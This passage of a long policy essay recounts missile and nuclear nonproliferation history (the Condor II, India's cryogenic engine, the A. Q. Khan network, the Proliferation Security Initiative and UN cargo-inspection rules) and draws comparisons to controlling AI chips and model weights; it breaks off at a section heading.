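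In June 1985 an MBB director told an Argentine general that political pressure at home and abroad prevented the company from continuing. He offered to move the work to another country, with a group of MBB's experts. Consen then took over management of the project, and several former MBB employees worked for its companies. MBB later admitted carrying out a feasibility study for the Condor II as late as 1987. Much of the first supplier's expertise therefore stayed with the project after the company formally withdrew.

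### The rules of the regime

The United States had been looking since 1982 for a way to stop exports like these. After several years of talks, it announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987 with Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany. The MTCR is an arrangement between governments, not a treaty. It has no inspectors or penalties, and each member applies the common rules through its own export law. This description largely follows *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington research institute that wants the rules loosened.

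The members are most concerned about rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Both numbers come from a 1983 US Defense Department working group. A specialist at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had estimated that the lightest nuclear warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The group based the range on Korea, the smallest theatre in which it expected such missiles to appear. A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so officials have to consider what a system could do, not only what its maker advertises.

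Any system over the threshold belongs to Category I, as do its main parts, such as complete stages, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles. Members commit to a "strong presumption" against exporting these, whatever the buyer says they are for. Members can make rare exceptions for finished systems, but the guidelines are stricter about factories, because a factory creates a new supplier. Space rockets are also covered, since the same rocket can lift a satellite or a warhead, so Argentina's claim that the Condor was a satellite launcher would not have exempted it. Category II covers items with many innocent uses, including propellants, nozzles and test equipment, and members decide on these case by case. Under a "no undercut" rule, when one member refuses a sale, the others agree to refuse it too, so a company gains nothing by being based in the country with the loosest controls.

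The regime is weakest on know-how. Its lists cover both technical data, such as drawings and specifications, and technical assistance, such as training and consulting. But *Intangible Threats* (Montiel 2025), a graduate student's proposal for reform, calls the guidance on such transfers brief and often ineffective. One of its examples is a man who sent specialised aeronautics software to a Beijing university with ties to the Chinese military. A supplier has to send a file or teach a skill only once, and the transfer does not pass through customs. Licensing rules for AI models, which are themselves files, face the same difficulty.

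### Arrests, raids and refusals

The London *Sunday Times* reported on the Condor in 1984, citing British government sources, and British, Israeli and US intelligence knew of it by then. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, began to press West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, the same year. Pressure on the companies increased after the MTCR began. In the autumn of 1987 American and British officials identified SNIA-BPD as a supplier. The United States had withheld US technology from the company, and resumed exports in April 1988 once Italy had answered its concerns. Around that time Italian officials found four stabiliser fins for the Condor, and their government ordered them destroyed. By the end of the year fin production in Italy had stalled, and the project's managers decided to make the fins in Argentina.

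Egypt's defence minister had recruited Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket scientist in California, to buy materials that Egypt could not lawfully export from the United States. One of them was carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite for nose cones and rocket nozzles. In June 1988 customs agents in Baltimore arrested an Egyptian officer as he tried to load some of it onto a military transport plane bound for Cairo. The Los Angeles Times' *5 Cited in Plot to Ship Missile Components* describes court papers that set out a scheme involving Egyptian diplomats, embassy cars and more than $1 million paid through a Swiss bank. The charges in *U.S. v. Helmy* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California, 1989) were illegal export and conspiracy. Helmy pleaded guilty to exporting about 190 kg of carbon-carbon and went to prison for 46 months.

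According to the Wisconsin Project's *Egypt's Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*, the trial judge described a complex conspiracy that Egypt had developed with Iraqi backing. President Hosni Mubarak dismissed the defence minister in April 1989. Egypt kept its $2 billion a year in American aid.

The project suffered other setbacks in 1988. In May a bomb destroyed the car of Consen's director; Israel was the main suspect, though a pro-Iranian group claimed the attack. In September the MTCR's members held their first full meeting, in Rome, and named the Condor II as a project to block. A month later American officials stopped a sale of solid-fuel mixers to Iraq. But Iraq could still buy other equipment. From February 1988 the Atlanta branch of an Italian state bank lent it between $600 million and $1 billion for machine tools, computers and other goods, some of them for the Condor.

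### How it ended in three countries

Consen filed for bankruptcy in June 1989. In September a US official told Congress, without giving a reason, that Egypt had left the project. One Argentine history attributes the withdrawal to a lack of money.

Argentina took longer to give up the missile. Carlos Menem became president in July 1989, when prices were rising by 150 percent a month and the country was $4 billion behind on its foreign debt. That September President George Bush urged him to suspend the project, and a Pentagon official told the head of Argentina's air force, José Juliá, that there would be no credits or assistance unless Argentina did so. Menem said at a press conference that he would continue. In April 1990 his defence minister announced that the project was frozen through "a political decision and lack of funds". Juliá told the State Department in May that it was dead, but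 an American official doubted this, replying that it "has died many times".

Argentine officers hid Condor II parts and obstructed an inventory, and a year later they turned away US observers whose visit President Menem had approved. Domingo Cavallo pushed harder than any other minister to really end the project. He had concluded that Argentina could not otherwise have good relations with the United States or get World Bank help with its debt. In May 1991 the government publicly cancelled the project and gave what remained to a civilian space agency. It shipped motors and airframes through Spain in January 1993 for destruction in the United States, and handed over the missing guidance systems in September. By then the United States had agreed to sell Argentina advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance. Argentina joined the MTCR in November 1993.

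FAS dates Iraq's withdrawal from the project to 1988, but other evidence contradicts this. Egyptian engineers worked at an Iraqi missile complex until 1990, and in June of that year the CIA judged that Iraq would be the first of the three partners to produce the Condor II. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August. War, sanctions and UN inspectors then stopped the work, which export licensing and diplomatic promises had failed to do.

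### Which cause did most

The refusals of 1987 and 1988 clearly caused delay. They covered items such as fins, mixers and carbon-carbon, which few companies outside the MTCR countries could replace. The buyers turned to smuggling, and Consen opened an office in Monaco, where the rules were looser. US defence intelligence told prosecutors in 1989 that the missile's completion was doubtful without Helmy's purchases, though this may be overstated because it supported a criminal case. The CIA's *Egypt* (1988), written two months before the arrests, forecast that restrictions on Western technology or cuts in Iraqi funding would set the Egyptian programme back but not halt it. Two years later the agency estimated that Iraq could begin production in the early 1990s with foreign help and in the mid-to-late 1990s without it. By that estimate, a complete cut-off would delay production by perhaps five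 years.

Technical and funding problems also delayed the project. Work in Argentina stalled in late 1988 because engineers could not get the guidance and control systems to work together, and Juliá said in 1989 that guidance work had stopped for months for lack of money. These problems were connected to suppliers' refusals, because Egypt threatened to cut its funding when Consen fell behind. A refusal can therefore do more damage than the loss of the part itself if the project's funders lose patience.

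The change of president mattered less than it might seem. Menem's elected predecessor, Raúl Alfonsín, signed secret decrees in 1985 and 1987 to continue the project, and American pressure in 1988 got little from him beyond the cancellation of a public launch. Menem also defended the missile before he took office and early in his term. By then the country was nearly bankrupt and needed what Washington could offer. Money therefore looks like the main reason Argentina gave up the missile when it did, and American pressure looks like the main reason it went from suspending the project for lack of funds to dismantling it under verification. The earlier refusals had left the missile unfinished, which made it easier to give up.

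Hardin called the case the most successful example of missile nonproliferation, and Walpole said that the MTCR had "worked extremely well". Both had worked on the problem for the US government. An unnamed US official quoted by the Wisconsin Project made a narrower claim, that the United States had stopped the project in Argentina before the blueprints were ready. Even so, Argentina kept some of the expertise. Most of the twenty engineers who built a small Argentine satellite that flew in 1996 had worked on the Condor. Other Condor engineers joined the project to build Argentina's later space rocket, the Tronador.

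### India's cryogenic engine

India's case shows how a refusal affects a buyer that keeps trying. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) ordered two cryogenic engines, and the know-how to make more, from Glavkosmos, the Soviet space-export agency. Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and get more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, so a rocket can put a heavier satellite into a high orbit. They are poorly suited to missiles because liquid hydrogen boils away, so a crew cannot keep the rocket fuelled and ready. The United States nevertheless treated the deal as a breach of the MTCR's rules, which cover rocket stages for any purpose, and imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations in May 1992.

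Russia gave way to US pressure in July 1993 because it wanted to launch Western satellites and work with the Americans on a space station, and both depended on Washington. It cancelled the transfer of know-how but kept selling hardware, and India received seven complete stages under the revised contract. India began its own engine programme in 1994. Its engine first flew on 15 April 2010 and failed within seconds of ignition. It first worked in flight on 5 January 2014, twenty and a half years after Russia's decision.

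The refusal does not account for all of that time. India would have needed years to make the engine even with Russian instruction, and the ready-made stages, which ISRO had been launching with since April 2001, made the work less urgent. Indian engineers had also spent time with the Russian designers before the deal changed, and the Indian engine closely resembles the Russian one. The refusal did not slow India's ballistic missiles, which do not use cryogenic engines. India first flew its Agni missile in 1989 and flew a version with a range of 5,000 km in 2012, before the cryogenic engine had worked.

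### Suppliers outside the regime

Both cases depended on the small number of sellers. Most companies with the skills for the Condor II were in countries that helped found the MTCR, and the United States could pressure their governments and sometimes the companies themselves. Only Russia was willing to teach India on terms India accepted, and Russia wanted something from Washington. The members' laws were weaker than their diplomacy. Italy charged nine former SNIA-BPD employees in 1989, but a court cleared them in 1992 because Italy had no law against such exports when they acted.

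The regime did not bind sellers outside it. China sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of well over 2,000 km in the regime's first year or so, while the seven members were working to stop the Condor II, which had less than half that range. North Korea never joined either, and according to the Wisconsin Project's account of the 1990s, Egypt put its main effort into the Scud after the Condor failed. Denial had thus kept Egypt from getting the better missile and left it working on a cruder one with a shorter range. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* adds that stricter enforcement among members mostly increases the profits of sellers outside the regime.

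Membership has since grown to 35 countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. China and Israel say they follow the rules without having joined, according to the association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*. One critic published by the association called the MTCR's achievements in limiting weapons of mass destruction "minimal at best and dubious at worst". But *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, also published by the association, describes the spread of missiles for such weapons as remarkably well contained, with North Korea and Iran as the serious exceptions. Mistry takes a middle position in *Beyond the MTCR*, arguing that the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination to acquire missiles but cannot ultimately prevent it from doing so.

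Defenders of the MTCR usually point to the Condor partners and to Brazil, Libya, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which gave up missile or space-rocket projects. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defence, and Argentina needed American help with its debt. Libya's decision came with an end to its isolation. Iran and North Korea have had no comparable relationship with Washington to protect, so refusals by MTCR members raised their costs but gave them little reason to stop. This fits Mistry's judgement better than either of the other two.

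The number of sellers has grown since 1987, most of all for drones. CSIS argues that American refusals to sell drones encouraged drone industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel and opened the market to China, which sells without the conditions the United States attaches. Ukraine's armed drones were Turkish when Russia invaded in February 2022. In September 2025 the United States began to review exports of some drones as if they were fighter aircraft, so the presumption of refusal no longer applies to them.

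## The A. Q. Khan nuclear supply network

A. Q. Khan, whose laboratory obtained North Korea's Nodong missile for Pakistan, also exported nuclear technology. From the late 1980s until 2003, he and a group of foreign engineers and traders supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with parts and plans for gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms, which sustain a chain reaction, begin to separate from the heavier ones. One centrifuge separates very little, so an enrichment plant links hundreds or thousands of them in cascades. Such plants can produce slightly enriched uranium for power stations or highly enriched uranium for bombs.

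### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that led the world in centrifuge technology. He stole plans for its centrifuges, returned to Pakistan, and built up the laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's bomb.

Historians disagree about how much the theft helped Pakistan. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, think that without it and the illegal purchases that followed, Pakistan would probably never have made much highly enriched uranium. Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, describes the plans as incomplete, inaccurate and based on a design Urenco had already abandoned. He adds that they did not explain why Urenco's engineers had chosen particular materials or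 dimensions. In his account, Pakistani engineers dropped a simpler machine they had been planning in favor of Khan's, and had to redo their plans for the whole enrichment effort.

Montgomery cites an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that Pakistan's eventual centrifuge design took six years to complete. Countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average. But a simple centrifuge enriches less uranium, so a plant needs more of them and more equipment to connect them. Pakistan may therefore have spent extra years developing its centrifuge but made up some of that time when building the plant.

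Pakistan's own industry could not make many of the parts, so Khan bought them abroad through suppliers and middlemen. He later sold through the same kind of contacts.

### What the network sold

The most detailed public record of a customer's purchases from the network is *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the UN system. The know-how came from one source, and intermediaries then coordinated the orders and subcontracted the manufacturing to companies elsewhere. The agency lists 13 countries that supplied or shipped goods for Libya's largest order, including Germany, Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa, South Korea and Malaysia.

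In Malaysia, Scomi Precision Engineering made centrifuge parts. Its workers knew their supervisor only as Tinner, according to OODA Loop (2004). Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco were Swiss engineers and central members of the network. Traders used Dubai as a transfer point, where they could store goods and relabel cargo. Malaysian investigators questioned B. S. A. Tahir, one of the main organisers. OODA Loop's *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium* summarises their report, which described the roles of businessmen and engineers from Turkey, Germany, Switzerland and Britain.

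Dividing the work this way meant that few participants needed to know its purpose. A different intermediary had done the same for Libya in 1986, when he hired engineers to design four other nuclear facilities. The engineers told the IAEA they knew that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but did not know who the client was.

Some of the equipment the network supplied was second-hand. Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on equipment in both Iran and Libya, neither of which had declared making any. In 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA centrifuge parts for comparison, and the agency concluded that the particles in Libya had arrived on imported equipment.

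The network was much better at supplying documents than at teaching. According to Albright and colleagues, Khan's contribution was to combine key equipment with instruction booklets, often digital, that made stolen information easier to use. In late 2001 the network also sold Libya a precision machine workshop to support its centrifuge programme. The nuclear weapon documents it supplied included handwritten notes that Pakistanis had taken at lectures by Chinese weapons experts, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Design That Ended Up in Libya*. The Libyans had no way to question the lecturers.

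Customers hoped to save time and money by buying whole production facilities and know-how instead of developing their own. Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), which introduces a talk by the BBC journalist Gordon Corera, predicted that other states would do the same. The three customers' experience suggests that buying saved them less time than they expected.

### How long the buyers took

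In 1987 a foreign intermediary gave Iran a one-page handwritten offer of a disassembled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, and materials for 2,000 machines, according to the IAEA (2006), which saw a copy. Iran says it received only part of this. Between 1997 and 2002, Iranian engineers assembled and tested centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, which was disguised as a watch factory. Dawn's *Iran made its own centrifuges* dates their first tests with uranium gas to 1999, and Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* dates them to 1998. Iran therefore took 11 or 12 years after the offer to reach this stage, and the tests used only about 1.6 kg of gas in total. In April 2006 Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to the level that power reactors use.

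From the early 1980s to 1992, a foreign expert helped Libyan technicians try to develop a centrifuge, but they never produced one that worked. Khan offered to sell Libya the technology in January 1984, but the Libyans declined because they did not have the people for it. In January 1991 they received some drawings and components, which officials thought were worth less than Libya had paid. After the UN imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen and received some of it, so the embargo delayed Libya but also left equipment available to Iran.

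Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges and components for 200 more, but its technicians did not successfully test one until October 2000. They started building cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had finished none by April 2002, when they moved the equipment for security reasons. Meanwhile, Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced model. Parts for these began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts. By December 2003 Libya had imported about two tonnes of uranium gas and enriched none of it.

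North Korea made the best use of what it got. It chose the better of the two Pakistani designs and, according to Montgomery, was probably making the parts at home by 2009. The start date is less certain, but if the first equipment arrived with the missile deals of the mid-1990s, this took more than ten years. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not speed it up, but enriched uranium has since helped the country build a larger stockpile.

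| Recipient | First designs or goods | Time to first result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Stolen plans, 1970s | About 6 years to a finished design | Highly enriched uranium for bombs |
| Iran | 1987 | 11–12 years to first tests with uranium gas | Large enrichment plants |
| Libya | 1991; assembled machines in 1997 | 3 years from the 1997 delivery to one working machine | No plant, no enriched uranium |
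| North Korea | Probably 1990s | Perhaps a decade or more to making parts at home | Working enrichment plants |

The comparison is a little unfair to Libya, which gave up about six years after its 1997 delivery. Six years after its own first purchase, Iran was still four years from its tests at Kalaye. The stronger evidence of Libya's weakness is that it spent ten years with a foreign expert and had no working machine.

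### Why Libya could not use what it bought

Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He was right about Libya. *Case Study: Libya*, by a US commission that reviewed intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, explains that analysts had long doubted Libya's programmes because the country had no high-technology industry and few trained scientists, and sanctions made it hard to buy complete systems. The programme was also badly run. Libya kept changing which government bodies were in charge of it and told inspectors that it had lost records in the process. Montgomery adds that Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, may have wanted a bargaining chip as much as a bomb.

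Iran's programme was also poorly managed, but its engineers could find their own mistakes, as when they traced the broken centrifuges to technicians handling them with bare hands. North Korea had made missiles for two decades, so it had factories and managers used to precision work.

US analysts became less sceptical that Libya could build a nuclear weapon when they learned how much it was buying. In 1999 they estimated that it could have one by 2015. Two years later they moved the date to 2007, which inspections later showed was unrealistic. The commission criticised analysts for treating purchases as capability, a mistake they made partly because spies had collected much more information about purchases than about anything else. Anyone who estimates a state's AI capability from the chips it has smuggled could make the same mistake.

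### How the network came apart

American and British intelligence had been inside the network for years before anyone shut it down. Jim Lawler, a former CIA officer, says in Spyscape's *Special Relationships, Part 3* that he led the team that discovered and penetrated it. By 2000 the agencies knew that centrifuge equipment was going to Libya. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, later said that if the agency acted on its first discovery, it would lose its sources and the network might grow back, but if it waited, dangerous goods might get through. The agency waited, and the large shipments of December 2002 reached Libya.

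Libya made the first move towards a settlement. In March 2003, as the Iraq war began, Qadhafi's son Saif and Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air" about weapons. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017) reconstructs the talks from interviews with nine former officials. The talks made no progress for six months because the Libyans wanted concessions first and would not accept inspections.

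That August, workers in Malaysia loaded five containers of centrifuge parts onto a ship. American satellites followed it to Dubai, where traders labelled the cargo "used machinery" and moved it to the *BBC China*, a German-owned vessel bound for Libya. Seizing the cargo would warn Khan, so the Americans approached Pakistan first. President Bush spoke to President Musharraf in New York on 24 September, and the next morning Tenet showed Musharraf Pakistani nuclear drawings that the CIA had taken from Khan. On 3 October, with the consent of Germany and Italy, the ship docked at the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed thousands of centrifuge parts.

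Four days later a British officer confronted the Libyans with the seizure, and they agreed to let American and British experts visit. In October the Libyans gave the experts incomplete answers. After the two governments presented more evidence in November, the Libyans admitted during a second visit in December that they had a nuclear weapons programme and had bought weapon designs from Khan. Libya publicly renounced its programmes on 19 December.

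Libya had already been negotiating since March, but the seizure made a partial confession untenable. The US commission called it a critical factor, and thought that Libya's lack of progress towards a bomb may have been another. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the talks, thought Qadhafi wanted to end his country's isolation and attract investment to its run-down oil industry. He also credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, then a few months old, with getting the ship into port. Supply controls, bad engineering and the promise of better relations with the West all pushed Libya towards disarmament, and it is not possible to say which of them would have been enough on its own.

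Khan confessed in early 2004 and spent years under house arrest. He later said that Pakistan's government had forced the confession. Pakistan would not let the IAEA question him. Courts in Germany and South Africa gave long prison sentences to people who had helped him. Swiss prosecutors did not charge the Tinners until December 2011, more than seven years after opening the case (Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, *Charges filed in the Tinner case*, 2011). By then the Tinners had agreed to plead guilty.

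### The designs on the computers

In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of computer files from the Tinners, most of them hard to read because of encryption. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that some of the files held designs for nuclear weapons smaller and more sophisticated than the one in Libya, which was for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. The newer designs would have been more useful to Iran and North Korea, which needed warheads small enough for their missiles. The Tinners also had two complete centrifuge designs, manufacturing instructions and operating manuals.

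Other copies of the weapon design probably existed. Peter Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* mentions reports that investigators found it on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. The IAEA also obtained centrifuge blueprints on CDs and a hard drive and determined that someone had scanned them in Dubai, according to Salon (2005). Pakistan denied that any foreigner had seen its weapon designs. It is unknown whether Iran or North Korea ever received the designs.

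In November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered the destruction of the Tinner files, saying it wanted to keep them from terrorists. A Swiss parliamentary report later described American pressure to destroy them, and a diplomat told Crail he suspected the aim was to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence. The destruction missed copies of some documents, which prosecutors found in their own archives a year after the order. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that officials later replaced the sensitive parts with filler text and destroyed those copies too.

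The spread of the Tinners' files is the closest historical match to the spread of AI model weights, which are also files that anyone can copy perfectly. The Tinners' files were roughly a hundredth the size of the 70-billion-weight model described earlier. As Albright and colleagues point out, the smugglers kept their designs off the internet because scarcity kept the price high, whereas the developers of open-weight models want people to use their files.

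Model weights are also easier to use than a weapon design, because they are a finished product, while the owner of a design still needs a factory to make the weapon. Libya had weapon documents for about two years and, as far as the IAEA could tell, never did anything with them. The agency concluded that Libya could not have made the components.

### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Kemp studied how about twenty countries developed centrifuges and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran. When the United States designed its nonproliferation policy in the 1950s, the tools needed to build centrifuges were at the leading edge of engineering. Kemp says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that this technical barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly every state can now build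 the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) summarises his findings as showing that fourteen countries got centrifuges with few people and modest technology. Small plants are also hard to detect.

He concludes that governments should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but did not build a bomb. He accepts that running a research programme is still difficult, and says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own institutions. In such countries, he says, technology controls can make the internal problems worse.

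Albright and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that pursued or obtained nuclear weapons over fifty years depended heavily on foreign supplies. Few countries have built centrifuges without help, and Albright and colleagues doubt that a developing country could build even simple ones on its own.

Much of this disagreement is about what the historical record can prove. Kemp asks what states could do without imports, while Albright and colleagues look at what proliferators actually did. States often buy parts even when they could make worse ones at home, so heavy imports do not prove that a state could not have managed without them. But Kemp's successful countries include industrial economies such as Italy and Sweden, whose success is weak evidence of what a country like Libya could do.

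Cases in which a supplier refused are better evidence. In 1998 Iran signed a contract with Russian organisations for an experimental plant to enrich uranium with lasers. Under US pressure, the Russian government refused to license some of the equipment, including the lasers. Iran combined the parts Russia delivered with lasers from European suppliers and ran the plant four times in late 2002 and early 2003. It raised the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7 percent to only 0.8 percent. The refusal plainly hurt the project, but enriching uranium with lasers is much harder than with the basic centrifuge Kemp writes about, so his argument may be right for an old, simple technology and still wrong for a difficult one.

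### What happens after the file arrives

Research on tacit knowledge, the skill that people can pass on only through practice and contact, helps explain why Khan's customers took so long. Michael Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* collects examples from nuclear weapons. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union documents on the American bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything the first laboratory had written down, but their first two tests failed. China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough uranium for two bombs in about 1982, but this apparently did little to speed up Pakistan's program.

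None of these examples isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry, and the Livermore designers failed partly because they insisted on trying something new. Access to an expert doesn't guarantee success either, since Libya had one for ten years and made less progress than Iraq. According to Albright and colleagues, documents and expert help from Germany in the late 1980s were critical to Iraq's fairly rapid progress on centrifuges before the 1991 Gulf War.

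Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but does not stop it. He also gives a reason to expect the delay to shrink. When biologists first learned to copy DNA using PCR, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but manufacturers later built that skill into a machine any laboratory could buy. If manufacturers built skill into machine tools in a similar way in the 1970s and 1980s, then Kemp and Dennis can both be right, because skill was the barrier and industry gradually removed it for the simplest centrifuges.

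Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages: diffusion, when new users get access to it; adoption, when they put it into production or wide use; integration, when they change their existing systems to work with it; and stabilization, when other states try to contain or reverse the results. Export controls and good security limit diffusion, while a lack of tacit knowledge and weak industry mostly obstruct adoption. Integration can fail because the systems are too complex, the management is poor, or the government does not want the result badly enough.

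Khan's network was very good at spreading centrifuge technology, but most of its customers got stuck trying to use it. The spread also helped efforts to stop proliferation. Because all the customers were buying parts for the same few designs, intelligence agencies could learn from a suspicious order in one country what to look for in the next. Knowledge of the machines later helped the makers of Stuxnet, a computer virus, sabotage Iran's enrichment plant. Montgomery therefore calls the spread of Khan's centrifuges, on balance, a success for nonproliferation.

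The evidence for the warnings is good, and the *BBC China* is the best example. The claim that Khan's help slowed his customers is harder to accept, because it assumes they would have done better alone, and Libya had already failed without him. Iran may have lost time on a poor design, but it ended up with so many centrifuges that their number was a main subject of the 2015 nuclear deal. North Korea, by Montgomery's own account, gained material for more weapons.

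Montgomery expects AI to meet the same obstacles as earlier technologies, though he is writing about AI as an aid to building or detecting nuclear weapons. A state that wants AI itself can adopt it more easily because a downloaded model already works, but integrating it still takes skilled people and competent management. Other governments would get less warning, because downloading a model does not require ordering and shipping thousands of aluminium tubes.

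## Ship searches, the Proliferation Security Initiative and UN sanctions

Acting on American intelligence, a Spanish warship stopped the cargo vessel *So San* in the Arabian Sea on 9 December 2002. A search found 15 Scud-type missiles from North Korea, 15 warheads and a supply of oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, all bound for Yemen. Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* reports that the ship flew no flag and that someone had obscured its name and nationality. Two days later the United States released the ship, and Yemen received the missiles.

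On the high seas, only a ship's flag state, the country that registered it, normally has authority over it. A warship may board a vessel that seems to have no nationality, and North Korea's registry listed no *So San*, so the boarding was lawful. Seizing the cargo would have been harder to justify, because in 2002 no treaty or UN resolution forbade North Korea to sell missiles or Yemen to buy them, and neither country had joined the MTCR. A White House spokesperson said there was authority to stop and search but "no clear authority to seize the shipment". The decision to release the ship embarrassed Washington and confounded the Spanish, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Yemen reportedly promised the Americans that it would not pass the missiles on.

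### What the PSI added

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków on 31 May 2003, partly in response to the *So San* incident. Eleven countries first signed its principles, and 105 had done so by June 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018). Participants promise to review their own laws, share information, and seriously consider letting others search ships that fly their flag. These commitments are not legally binding, and the PSI has no secretariat or budget. Experts from 21 of the countries plan its work. Members held more than 85 workshops and exercises between 2003 and 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*.

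The United States also signed boarding agreements with 11 flag states between 2004 and 2010. More than 70 percent of merchant ships fly the flag of a country other than their owner's, often one with low taxes and light rules, so a smuggler's ship may well fall under the authority of Panama or Liberia. Those two and the Marshall Islands had the largest registries by tonnage, and all three signed. Under the agreements, a flag state typically has two hours to refuse an American request to board. Without one, diplomats have to find an official who can give permission while the ship keeps sailing.

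PSI members often find it easier to wait until the ship reaches a port, where local law applies and officials can hold it for any breach, such as a false cargo declaration. They call this the "broken tail-light" approach, after the police practice of stopping a car for a minor fault. Italy searched the *BBC China* in port, though officials disagree about whether that was a PSI operation.

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) gave its members no new authority on the high seas. A boarding agreement may allow a search without allowing a seizure, and government ships and aircraft are exempt. In the summer of 2002, a Pakistani military transport plane collected missile cargo in North Korea, and PSI members could not lawfully have intercepted it. China and Pakistan stayed out of the initiative. The Congressional Research Service is not sure that the PSI would have changed what happened to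 the *So San*. It probably would not have, because the Spanish already had the right to board but no law prohibited the cargo. Washington tried to include interdiction in Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, on weapons of mass destruction, but China had the word removed.

### How the UN rules widened

After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, UN Security Council Resolution 1718 banned the country from exporting missiles and other states from buying them, so a customer in Yemen's position would now be breaking UN sanctions. Enforcement was slow to start, and the Council's sanctions committee blacklisted nobody until April 2009, when it chose three North Korean firms from a US list of 11 and a Japanese list of 14, Arms Control Today reported. Meanwhile, the rules on searches became stricter with almost every new resolution.

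| Resolution | Cargo in a state's own territory | Ships on the high seas |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006), North Korea | Inspection "as necessary" | No specific rule |
| 1874 (2009), North Korea | Inspection on reasonable grounds; duty to seize banned goods | Inspection if the flag state consents; if not, it must send the ship to a port |
| 1929 (2010), Iran | Inspection on reasonable grounds; duty to seize banned goods | Inspection if the flag state consents |
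| 2270 (2016), North Korea | Duty to inspect all cargo, including air freight and goods in transit | No change |
| 2375 and 2397 (2017), North Korea | Duty to impound ships in port that have probably carried banned goods | Consent still needed; the UN may blacklist ships whose flag state refuses to cooperate |

States must do what the Security Council "decides", while "calls upon" is closer to a strong request. In 2009 the Council called upon states to inspect suspect cargo, but decided that they must seize any banned goods they found (full text in the United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms* (2009)). A government could therefore leave a container shut, but if it opened the container and found missile parts, it had to seize them. China voted in favour and warned that states must never use or threaten force.

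The resolution of 2016 closed the first of these gaps on paper. Until then, states had to inspect cargo only when they had grounds for suspicion, as King's College London's *New UN and US sanctions on North Korea* (2016) explains. The resolution required them to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea, and to refuse landing and overflight to aircraft carrying banned goods. It also told states to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans in subjects that could help the country's nuclear or missile work. And it banned transfers of any item, except food or medicine, that a state judges could directly contribute to the capabilities of North Korea's armed forces. The Council did not have AI in mind, but the wording of that ban would cover a server of AI chips for the North Korean army.

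No comparable duty covers the other sanctioned states. Resolution 1929 on Iran passed with 12 votes, with Brazil and Turkey voting against, and is one of the six resolutions that took effect again in September 2025. Russia and China treat those resolutions as void, so a French customs officer would have to seize cargo that a Chinese officer would treat as ordinary trade. Russia is under no UN sanctions, so only national laws provide grounds to search a shipment of chips bound for Moscow.

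### The *Light* and the *Chong Chon Gang*

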